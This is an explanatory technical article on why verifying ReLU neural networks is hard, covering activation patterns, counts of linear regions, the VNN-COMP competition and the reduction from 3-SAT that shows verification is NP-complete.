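# Why neural networks are hard to verify: activation patterns, network size and the methods built to cope

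## What verification asks, and why activation patterns matter

Neural network verification means proving that a network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, not just on those someone has tested. It belongs to formal verification, the older practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces that practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials was correct. Interest in doing the same for neural networks comes mostly from uses such as aviation, driving and medical diagnosis, where even a rare error can do serious harm.

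The main obstacle to verification is the number of cases to check. Most networks that researchers verify consist of units that are each either on or off for a given input, and a network with n such units has up to 2^n combinations. Checking them one by one soon becomes impossible as n grows, and verification methods differ largely in how they avoid doing so.

### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, into another by passing it through a sequence of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives from the previous layer by a fixed number, called a weight, then adds up the results and adds another fixed number, called its bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets them from data. The weighted sum plus the bias is an affine function of the neuron's inputs,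 though much of the literature loosely calls it "linear". The neuron then applies an activation function to the result. The usual one in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score for each class, and the class with the best score is the network's answer.

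A specification is a set of allowed inputs and a condition that every resulting output must meet. In Albarghouthi's example, a robot's controller must never output "right" when there is an obstacle on the robot's right. Such properties cover only part of what a user wants. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that an image classifier does it. Albarghouthi is among those who think choosing the right properties is harder than proving them.

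Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines it for a particular input and a number epsilon. The allowed inputs are all those within a distance epsilon of the original. In the most common version, this means that no single value has changed by more than epsilon. The network is locally robust if the original class scores higher than every other class for all allowed inputs. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of that one input.

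Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, which is an allowed input whose output breaks the specification. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard labels, SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, in which case the property holds.

Testing can find an input that violates a property, but it can hardly ever show that none exists, because nearly all of the allowed inputs remain untried however many tests the network passes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose every value may move up or down by at most one level, a change too small to notice. If no value is already at an end of the scale, each has three options, which gives 3^3072 images, or about 5 × 10^1465. Smaller images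 also have too many variants to test. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel produce 2^784 images. Most specifications also treat the inputs as real numbers, which makes the set infinite.

### Why a linear network is easy

Without activation functions, a network's first layer would compute W₁x + b₁, where x is the input, W₁ the table of weights and b₁ the list of biases. Its second layer would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. This multiplies out to (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again one table of numbers times x plus one list of constants. A function of this form is called affine, and the whole network would be a single affine function even if it had a hundred layers.

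Checking a single affine function requires solving a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Fast algorithms for this have existed for decades, and the simplex method is the standard one. To prove that an output y never exceeds 5, one maximises y over the allowed inputs and checks that the maximum is at most 5. A specification with several output conditions needs one linear program for each, so checking local robustness for a ten-class classifier takes nine.

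ReLUs spoil this, and a very small network is enough to see how. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

This example is the first part of a worked example by Singh and colleagues, which *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) also uses. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give y = 1. The point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives y = 0, whereas an affine function would give 1 there too. So the inputs with y of at least 1 do not form a convex set, which would contain the whole straight line between any two of its points. The points that satisfy the constraints of a linear program always form a convex set, so no single linear program can describe these inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) attributes the difficulty of verification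 to this non-convexity, which the activation functions cause.

### Four patterns, four linear programs

The way round it is to fix in advance which neurons are on. A ReLU neuron is on when its z is positive, so that the value passes through unchanged, and off when its z is negative, so that the output is zero. (At exactly zero both descriptions give the same output, and it does not matter which one uses.) The activation pattern of an input is the list saying which neurons are on and which are off. Two neurons allow four patterns. In this example the two diagonals of the square of allowed inputs cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern:

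| z1 | z2 | Triangle | y on that triangle | Largest y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | right | 2·x1 | 2, along the edge x1 = 1 |
| on | off | top | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | left | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program. In the first, both neurons are on, so y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The constraints are that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Since x1 cannot exceed 1, the maximum is 2. In the second row, z2 is off, so y = x1 + x2, with the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The maximum is again 2, at the top right corner of the square. The third row is the mirror image of the second.

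The largest of the four answers is 2, which proves that y ≤ 2 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample to the stricter specification y ≤ 1.5.

### The 2^n argument

The same procedure works on any ReLU network. Once a pattern is fixed, every ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Both are affine operations, so the network collapses as a purely linear one does. The conditions that hold the pattern in place (z ≥ 0 for each neuron that is on, z ≤ 0 for each that is off) are linear inequalities too. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines the set of inputs that satisfy them as the region belonging to the pattern; a common name for it is an activation region. *E-Globe* (2026) accordingly treats verification as a problem with two levels:

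largest y over all allowed inputs = the maximum, over all patterns a, of the largest y over the allowed inputs with pattern a

The inner level is a linear program, which is easy to solve. The outer level runs over all 2^n strings of n zeros and ones, where n is the number of ReLU neurons, so each additional neuron doubles the work. At a million linear programs a second, a network with 30 ReLUs would take 18 minutes and one with 60 would take more than 36,000 years.

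Katz and colleagues describe writing each ReLU as an either-or condition and giving the result to a general-purpose solver. In the worst case, a network with n ReLUs produces 2^n sub-problems, and they report that this also happens in practice. Earlier dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of perhaps 10 to 20 neurons, which is roughly the limit one would expect from this exponential growth.

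Still, 2^n is only an upper bound, because some patterns may not occur for any input. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a two-neuron network in which the second neuron can never be on while the first is off, which leaves three of the four patterns. To know how far below 2^n a real network falls, one has to count its patterns.

The number of activation patterns to check also depends on the set of allowed inputs. If the toy network's x1 is limited to between 0.5 and 1 and x2 to between −0.2 and 0.2, then z1 and z2 are both at least 0.3, so both neurons are always on and one linear program is enough. Verifiers therefore start by computing a lower and an upper bound for each z. A neuron is undecided ("unstable" in the literature) if its bounds lie on both sides of zero, and only undecided neurons have to be considered both on and off. With U undecided neurons, the worst case is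 2^U patterns, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, so settling ten more neurons in advance divides it by 1,024. Robustness is usually easier to prove for a small epsilon than for a large one because fewer neurons can switch within a smaller input set.

This argument shows only that listing the patterns is slow, so other methods could be faster. Most current verifiers use branch and bound, which fixes the states of a few neurons at a time and discards many patterns together when a bound rules them all out. But there is reason to doubt that any method will be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found a fast general algorithm for any of the many problems in that class.

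### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that lists all the activation patterns and solves a linear program for each is both sound and complete.

Many methods give up completeness to gain speed. Liu and colleagues explain that these methods compute a set of outputs that contains everything the network can produce and possibly more. Constraints that are looser than the network in this way are called a relaxation. In the toy network, neither z1 nor z2 can exceed 2, so neither ReLU can output more than 2, and y cannot exceed 4. This is a sound proof of y ≤ 4, and it needs no linear programs. But on the specification y ≤ 3, which is also true, the method can only return "unknown". The bound of 4 assumes that both neurons reach their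 maximum on the same input, which never happens.

### The verification competition

Much of the evidence on how verifiers perform comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which researchers have run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, whose results were presented in Lisbon in July 2026. Thirteen tools took part, and the benchmarks contained 3,618 instances, each consisting of one network, one specification and one time limit. All networks came in the ONNX file format and all specifications in VNN-LIB, and the organisers ran the tools themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which were to total no more than six hours. For one well-known set of aircraft networks,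 that came to 116 seconds per instance. Under such limits, even a complete verifier often runs out of time before it reaches an answer.

A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

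Scoring is awkward because the organisers usually do not know the true answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. The organisers allow this margin because computers round when they run a network, while many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers.

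Tools can report a property as proved without submitting the proof, so a false "proved" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks partly fill this gap. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks constructed so that the right answers are known, with the property holding for half of them and failing for the rest. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods.

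Verification tools do make mistakes, because a sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the main track had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample. The counts range from one for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype whose developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

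### Three measures of size

People usually state a network's size as its number of parameters, but the 2^n argument depends on the number of ReLU neurons, which grows much more slowly. A layer of w neurons fed by another layer of w neurons has w² weights and w biases, but it adds only w on/off choices. For w = 250, that is 62,750 parameters and 250 choices. Input dimension, the number of values that go into the network, is a third quantity.

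Some of the competition's networks show how far the three can drift apart. The ReLU counts follow from the layer sizes that Ladner and colleagues give:

| Network | Parameters | ReLU neurons | Input values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy network above | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 128 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 300 | 5 |
| Digit classifier (CORA) | about 575,000 | 1,750 | 784 |
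| Colour-image classifier (CORA) | about 1.1 million | 1,750 | 3,072 |

The networks in the last two rows both have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The second has nearly twice as many parameters only because each neuron in its first layer needs 3,072 weights instead of 784. The additional 572,000 weights add no on/off choices. A large network can also have few inputs. Another benchmark in the competition contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, the same number as the aircraft networks.

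Input dimension matters because a verifier can split the input set instead of splitting neurons. PyRAT, which came third, does this on small problems and switches to splitting ReLUs on larger ReLU networks. With five inputs, halving the range of each produces 32 smaller boxes, and fewer neurons are likely to be undecided in each box. With 3,072 inputs, it produces 2^3072 boxes, far more than the 2^1750 patterns that the colour-image classifier could have.

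## Counting the activation patterns of a 300-neuron network

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid mid-air collisions. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. As *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes, each network receives five numbers (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both) and passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs. Five outputs score the possible advisories. Each network has 13,305 parameters, with 300 in the first layer, 12,750 in the next five together and 255 in the output layer.

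A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 conceivable activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, regardless of how many inputs it has. But this network's five inputs determine the state of all 300 neurons, so nearly all of those patterns cannot occur.

### Cutting up the input space

A neuron in the first layer switches where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero. With two inputs, those points form a line, with three a plane, and in general a flat surface called a hyperplane. The neuron is on for inputs on one side of the hyperplane and off for inputs on the other. The number of first-layer patterns is therefore the number of pieces its hyperplanes cut the input space into.

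In two dimensions, one line divides the plane into two pieces, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses both at different points is cut into three stretches, and each stretch splits one existing piece in two, which brings the total to seven. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but at least one never occurs, no matter how the lines are drawn. The gap grows quickly with the number of neurons. Fifty lines make at most 1,276 pieces, while 50 neurons have 2^50, or about 10^15, conceivable patterns.

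The same argument works in any dimension. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of pieces that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions. The last hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the other n − 1 cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing piece, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

The solution is R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit this formula to Thomas Zaslavsky's work of 1975. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, which roughly means that nudging them slightly would not change the count. For 50 neurons and five inputs:

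1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

The second layer is less simple because its inputs have already passed through ReLUs. Within any one first-layer region, though, the first layer is affine, so each second-layer neuron's z is an affine function of the five original inputs. Its boundary is therefore flat within that region, although it may bend on entering the next. The second layer's 50 neurons thus cut each first-layer region into at most 2,369,936 parts, and the third layer does the same to each of those parts. After six layers, the bound is 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38.

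Serra and colleagues attribute this product to a 2017 paper by Guido Montúfar and tighten it. A neuron that is off outputs zero, so if only a few neurons in a layer are on, later layers depend on only a few numbers and cannot divide the region as finely. The refinement changes nothing for ACAS Xu, because its 50 neurons per layer far exceed its five input dimensions.

Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, suggest restating such counts as powers of two, which gives the smallest number of neurons that could produce as many regions. The hyperplane bound lowers this number for ACAS Xu from 300 to 127, but 2^127 linear programs are still far too many to solve.

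### A million pieces from 121 parameters

One might suspect that the remaining explosion comes from loose bounding. A small network with one input shows that it can be real. Its building block is the tent map, which needs two ReLUs:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Suppose a second copy of T takes the first copy's output as its input. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output rises to 1 and falls back to 0. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first copy's output falls from 1 to 0, and the second copy's output rises and falls again. T(T(x)) therefore has four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number.

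Twenty copies give 2^20 = 1,048,576 pieces. Each piece is a linear region, a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. The network has 121 parameters, with four in the first layer, six in each of the next 19 layers and three in the output layer. In a network with a single input and one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one piece, so such a network would need 1,048,575 neurons to produce as many pieces.

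The tent network has 40 ReLUs. For inputs between 0 and 1, one of the two ReLUs in each layer never switches off (except at exactly zero), while the other switches on and off. All 2^20 combinations of the 20 switching neurons occur, so the 2^n argument is exact for those neurons.

Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio extended this kind of construction to several inputs in 2014. They divided each layer's neurons into one group per input, and each group folds its input into a zigzag, so the numbers of pieces multiply across inputs as well as across layers. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, as *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) summarizes the result. Many researchers took this as an explanation of why deep networks work well.

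Serra and colleagues found a zigzag with one more piece per layer, which raises the guaranteed number of regions. For six layers of 50 ReLUs and five inputs, their formula gives 11^25 × 2,369,936, or about 2.6 × 10^32. Some choice of weights therefore gives a network of exactly ACAS Xu's shape at least that many regions, so no upper bound based only on layer sizes can be lower than this.

### The average case

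Training is unlikely to produce such carefully arranged weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, therefore studied networks with random weights and biases. For a network with d inputs and at least d neurons, they proved that within any sufficiently large cube of input space

average number of activation regions per unit of volume ≤ (T × neurons)^d / d!

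where T is now a constant, unrelated to the tent map. Depth does not appear in the formula. With T set to 1, ACAS Xu gets 300^5 / 120, or about 2 × 10^10, which is roughly 2^34. A single layer of 300 neurons would have at most 1.99 × 10^10 regions by the hyperplane formula, so on this estimate the six layers gain nothing over one.

The theorem rests on four assumptions. The weights must come from a continuous distribution. The biases must too, even once the weights are known, which excludes networks whose biases all start at zero. Each neuron's z must not, on average, change too steeply as the input changes, and the biases must not cluster too tightly around any value. The theorem also excludes networks in which several neurons share the same weights, such as convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

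With one input, a new region begins wherever some neuron's z crosses zero, so a neuron can produce many regions only if its z crosses zero many times. If the neuron's bias is random, this is likely only when z has large and frequent swings, which require steep slopes. If slopes are moderate, each neuron adds only a few crossings per unit of length, and the number of regions along a line is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. In d dimensions, it is roughly proportional to the number of neurons to the power d. The tent network exceeds this limit because its slope doubles with every layer, reaching 2^19 at the last pair of ReLUs, and because each threshold is exactly in the middle of the range.

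T depends on the limits set for steepness and for the bunching of biases, and it could be large. The formula raises T to the power d, so T = 2 would multiply the ACAS Xu estimate by 32 and T = 10 would multiply it by 100,000. The bound is also per unit of volume, so it depends on how the inputs are scaled. Setting T to 1 and ignoring volume matches an informal argument that Hanin and Rolnick make about the total over the whole input space, rather than the bound they proved. That bound is an average over random networks, so a particular network could exceed it. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that their constants stay bounded during training, so whether the bound holds for trained networks is an empirical question.

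### Counts in trained networks

The best available check for five inputs comes from Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. They trained small networks to sort points from three random clusters and then listed every region. Their algorithm starts from the pattern of one input and solves a linear program for each neuron to see whether flipping it leads to a neighbouring region. It then repeats this for each new region until none are left. The table compares their average counts for networks with layers of 16 ReLUs with the three ways of estimating:

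| ReLU neurons | Regions counted | neurons^5 / 5! | Hyperplane bound | 2^n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 269,000 | 280,000 | 4.7 × 10^7 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 48 | 1.78 million | 2.12 million | 3.3 × 10^11 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 64 | 5.03 million | 8.95 million | 2.2 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The average-case formula is within a factor of two each time, while the hyperplane bound is already more than 400 million times too high at 64 neurons. The formula overshoots more as the networks get deeper, so its estimate of 2 × 10^10 for ACAS Xu may be somewhat high. That estimate is also an extrapolation from much smaller networks.

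There are also partial counts for ACAS Xu. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports an exact analysis of "property 2", one of ten standard specifications, which restricts the inputs to a certain range. The method splits the input set whenever a neuron can be both on and off, so it should end with one output set for each pattern that occurs. For a dozen of the networks, it produced between 114,155 and 679,523 output sets. On another network, it did not finish within 48 hours. The largest count took 18 hours, or about ten sets a second. At that rate, 2 × 10^10 regions would take about 60 years. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) also attributes its failure to beat ReluVal on property 1 to the many regions in that property's large input range, which ReluVal does not fully compute.

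Hanin and Rolnick tested whether training could drive the number of regions up towards the worst case, especially on a task that rewards complexity. They trained networks on the MNIST digits and counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near neurons²/2, as the formula predicts for two dimensions, then dipped slightly and recovered over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then replaced some of the labels with random ones, which the network had to memorise. Along lines through the input space, a network with 96 ReLUs still had roughly 96 regions, and slightly more when it had more to memorise. In a third experiment, a network of the same size memorised random labels for random points in the plane. Its count rose above the predicted 4,608, but only by a small factor.

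These are counts on lines and planes. For MNIST, they say little directly about the number of regions in the full input space.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, ran a similar experiment for much longer and found that the count can also collapse. They trained networks with three layers of 32 ReLUs on random points with random labels and listed every region inside a fixed square. All the networks started with about 1,150 regions. With 500 points to learn, the average rose to 4,341 after 30,000 epochs. With 10,000 points, it fell to 41 by the end of training, and the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. Hanin and Rolnick had also found that the number of regions stopped growing when the task became too hard to learn. With three inputs, Qi and colleagues counted about 12,660 regions at the start. After 100 epochs, there were 12,209 for networks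 trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 for those trained on 100,000.

Training did change the count, raising it by a factor of almost four and lowering it by a factor of 28 in the two-input experiment. Neither group saw anything like the exponential growth that the tent network allows. Fitting random labels is an artificial task, but it is the kind of task on which one would most expect a network to use many regions.

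### Why counting is hard

All of these exact counts are for small networks, few inputs or restricted input sets. Gaines and Bi could not finish counting the regions of a housing-price network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, and stopped after eight million. The average-case formula suggests a total of nearly 2 × 10^12.

Serra and colleagues counted regions over the full 784-pixel input space of MNIST, but their networks had only 22 neurons in two hidden layers. They gave each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and used an optimisation solver to find every combination of values that some image could produce. They trained ten networks for each way of dividing the 22 neurons between the layers. The median running time for networks with 19 neurons in the first layer and three in the second was about 450,000 times that for networks with one in the first and 21 in the second. A very narrow first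 layer reduces each image to one or two numbers, so the second layer can divide the input space into relatively few regions.

Serra and Ramalingam estimated the counts for the same networks without listing every pattern. Their method adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining patterns, until none are left. If some patterns usually remain after r rounds, there are probably more than about 2^r in total. This gave lower bounds of a similar order of magnitude to the true counts, and on networks with many patterns it was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting. They also improved the upper bound by accounting for neurons that never switch. The new bound closed 98% of the gap between the older bound and the true count when the second layer had a single neuron, but almost none of it when the two layers were of similar size.

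Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, explain why no fast exact method is likely to exist. They found six definitions of "linear region" in use, so they first had to settle what to count. Two definitions count activation patterns, either all of them or only those whose regions have full dimension (so a line or point in the plane would not count). The other four depend only on the function that the network computes, and differ on whether a region must be convex, whether it must be connected and whether it includes its boundary. The choice can matter even for tiny networks, and one of their examples has six ReLUs and eight activation patterns but computes only three different affine functions. Stargalla and colleagues say that confusing the definitions has caused minor errors in earlier papers, including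 a proof about one definition that works only for another.

Exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest of them. The hyperplane formula takes seconds to evaluate, but it is exact only for hyperplanes in general position. The hard cases are special arrangements, for example with all biases at zero, where every hyperplane passes through the same point.

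Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region is already NP-hard under the four definitions that depend on the function. The proof uses a network that outputs zero everywhere except perhaps on a few tiny bumps, and checking for a bump amounts to solving a logic puzzle. With three hidden layers, even roughly estimating the number of regions is hard. Stargalla and colleagues construct networks that have either one region or at least 2^d + 1, where d is the number of inputs, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard.

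These are worst-case results, and they matter only as the number of inputs grows. For d = 5, 2^d + 1 is just 33. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that the regions of networks trained in the usual way might be easier to count, because there seem to be fewer of them.

### What the counts mean for a verifier

The ACAS Xu networks have far fewer activation patterns than 2^300. Trained networks of this size probably have about 10^10 regions in total, and in many of the ACAS Xu networks, under a million patterns occurred within the input range of property 2. Listing every pattern is slow but sometimes feasible.

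This depends on having only five inputs. The digit classifier from the verification competition has 784 inputs and seven layers of 250 neurons. Because it has more inputs than neurons in any layer, the hyperplane bound for each layer is the full 2^250, and the product over seven layers is 2^1750, the same as the naive bound. The average case is little better. If depth makes no difference, the 1,750 neurons can be treated as a single layer, for which the hyperplane formula gives about 2^1733. For the competition's colour-image classifier, which has more inputs (3,072) than neurons (1,750), Hanin and Rolnick's bound is also the full 2^1750.

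Input dimension also matters for local robustness checks, even though they leave fewer neurons undecided. If 100 neurons remain undecided, all in one layer, then at most about 79 million patterns can occur with five inputs, while all 2^100 (about 10^30) can occur with 784. Listing every pattern is therefore infeasible for image classifiers, even on small neighbourhoods, unless very few neurons are undecided.

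Proofs about a network with many regions can still be short. Neighbouring regions may be nearly alike. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many regions had similar affine functions. Some properties also have short proofs however many regions there are. For example, the tent network's output never exceeds 1 when its input is between 0 and 1. To prove this, it is enough to check, in two cases, that a single tent maps every number between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range, and then apply that fact to each of the 20 copies in turn. Listing the patterns would take 1,048,576 linear programs.

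## Logic puzzles written as networks: the proof that verification is NP-complete

As the tent network shows, a large number of activation patterns does not by itself make verification hard. The main reason to doubt that any method can be fast on every network comes from Katz and colleagues, who showed in 2017 how to rewrite any logic puzzle of a kind called 3-SAT as a verification problem for a ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and in more than 50 years of trying, nobody has found a method that does.

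### 3-SAT and NP-completeness

A 3-SAT puzzle has a number of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables, possibly with a "not" in front, and at least one of the three parts must hold. Here is a small puzzle with four variables and three clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The first clause fails only if a, b and c are all false, which rules out two of the 16 possible assignments (d can be true or false). The other two clauses also rule out two each, with no overlap, so ten assignments solve the puzzle. Some puzzles have no solution. For example, putting "not" in front of some, all or none of three variables gives eight different clauses, and a puzzle containing all eight rules out all eight possible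 assignments.

A puzzle with 300 variables has 2^300 assignments, as many as the conceivable activation patterns of an ACAS Xu network. Finding a solution may take a very long time, but checking a proposed one only requires reading through the clauses. Such puzzles belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

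A problem is NP-hard if one can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT has been known to be NP-complete since the early 1970s. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in early December 2026. All the hardness results below depend on the assumption that P and NP differ or on a stronger one.

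### Building the network

To turn the puzzle into a network, give the network one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then add one ReLU for each clause:

| Clause | ReLU | Outputs 1 when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a or b or c | ReLU(1 − a − b − c) | a, b and c are 0 |
| not a or b or not c | ReLU(a − b + c − 1) | a and c are 1, b is 0 |
| not b or c or d | ReLU(b − c − d) | b is 1, c and d are 0 |

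The input to each ReLU is 1 minus the number of parts of the clause that hold, with "not a" counting as 1 − a. In the second row, 1 − (1 − a) − b − (1 − c) simplifies to a − b + c − 1. When every variable is 0 or 1, the ReLU outputs 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise.

But a specification made of linear inequalities can only require each input to lie between 0 and 1, and the construction fails when inputs are fractions. If every input is ½, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5, so no clause ReLU switches on, even if the puzzle has no solution.

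Two more ReLUs for each variable solve the problem. The sum ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) is the distance between a and ½. It equals ½ if a is 0 or 1 and is smaller for anything in between. The network's output is then

y = (the distances of a, b, c and d from ½, added up) − (the outputs of the three clause ReLUs)

The four distances add up to at most 2, and the clause ReLUs can only lower the total. So y reaches 2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and no clause fails. For example, a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1 solves the puzzle and gives y = 2. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0, the second clause fails and y = 1.

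The specification to verify is that y stays below 2 whenever all inputs are between 0 and 1. Any counterexample is a solution of the puzzle, and if the puzzle has no solution, the specification holds. For the unsolvable puzzle with eight clauses, the same construction gives a network with 14 ReLUs. A solution would need an output of 1.5, but the network's output never exceeds 0.5.

In general, n variables and m clauses give a network with 2n + m ReLUs in a single hidden layer, which a computer can write down almost immediately. This compact version comes from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022). Katz and colleagues' original network has more layers and counts the satisfied clauses instead of subtracting the broken ones.

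The construction also works for local robustness. A second output that always equals 2 is added to the network, and the two outputs are treated as the scores of two classes. When every input is ½, y is 0, so the constant class has the higher score. With epsilon set to ½, the allowed inputs are again those between 0 and 1, and the network is locally robust only if y never reaches 2. With larger weights, the same argument would work for an arbitrarily small epsilon.

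### Two gaps in the original proof

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions in a different way. For a small number such as 0.1, their network computes ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) for each input x, and the specification requires the result to lie between 0 and 0.1. They stated that x meets this requirement only if it is within 0.1 of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets it. At x = ½, for example, both ReLUs output 0, so the result is 0, which the specification allows. An input of all halves would therefore count as a solution to every puzzle, even an unsolvable one. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a 2021 journal version, and Sälzer and Lange proposed using the distance from ½ as an alternative.

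The other gap is in the proof that the problem is in NP. The natural certificate is a counterexample, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But the inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The original proof did not show that if a counterexample exists, there is one with a reasonable number of digits. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2021 version did not show this either.

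Their repair uses the activation pattern as the certificate. The pattern takes one bit per ReLU, and fixing it leaves a single linear program. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with a manageable number of digits, so whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too. The original claim was therefore correct, and deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

The repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of activation patterns. If the number of ReLUs stays fixed while the rest of the problem grows, the number of patterns stays fixed too, and verification takes polynomial time.

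### Counterexamples are short, proofs may not be

A counterexample to a property of the digit classifier from the verification competition is a list of 784 numbers, and checking it takes one run of the network. When a property holds, there is no known kind of proof that is always as quick to check. A verifier can always record its complete search through the cases, but that record may grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

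Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. Proving that a specification holds for every allowed input is coNP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange note. Most researchers expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, no proof format can provide a short proof of every true property.

This matters for the competition, which currently accepts an answer of "proved" without requiring a proof. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. Tools could produce proofs for many instances, but in the worst case the files would be enormous.

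### Very simple networks are hard too

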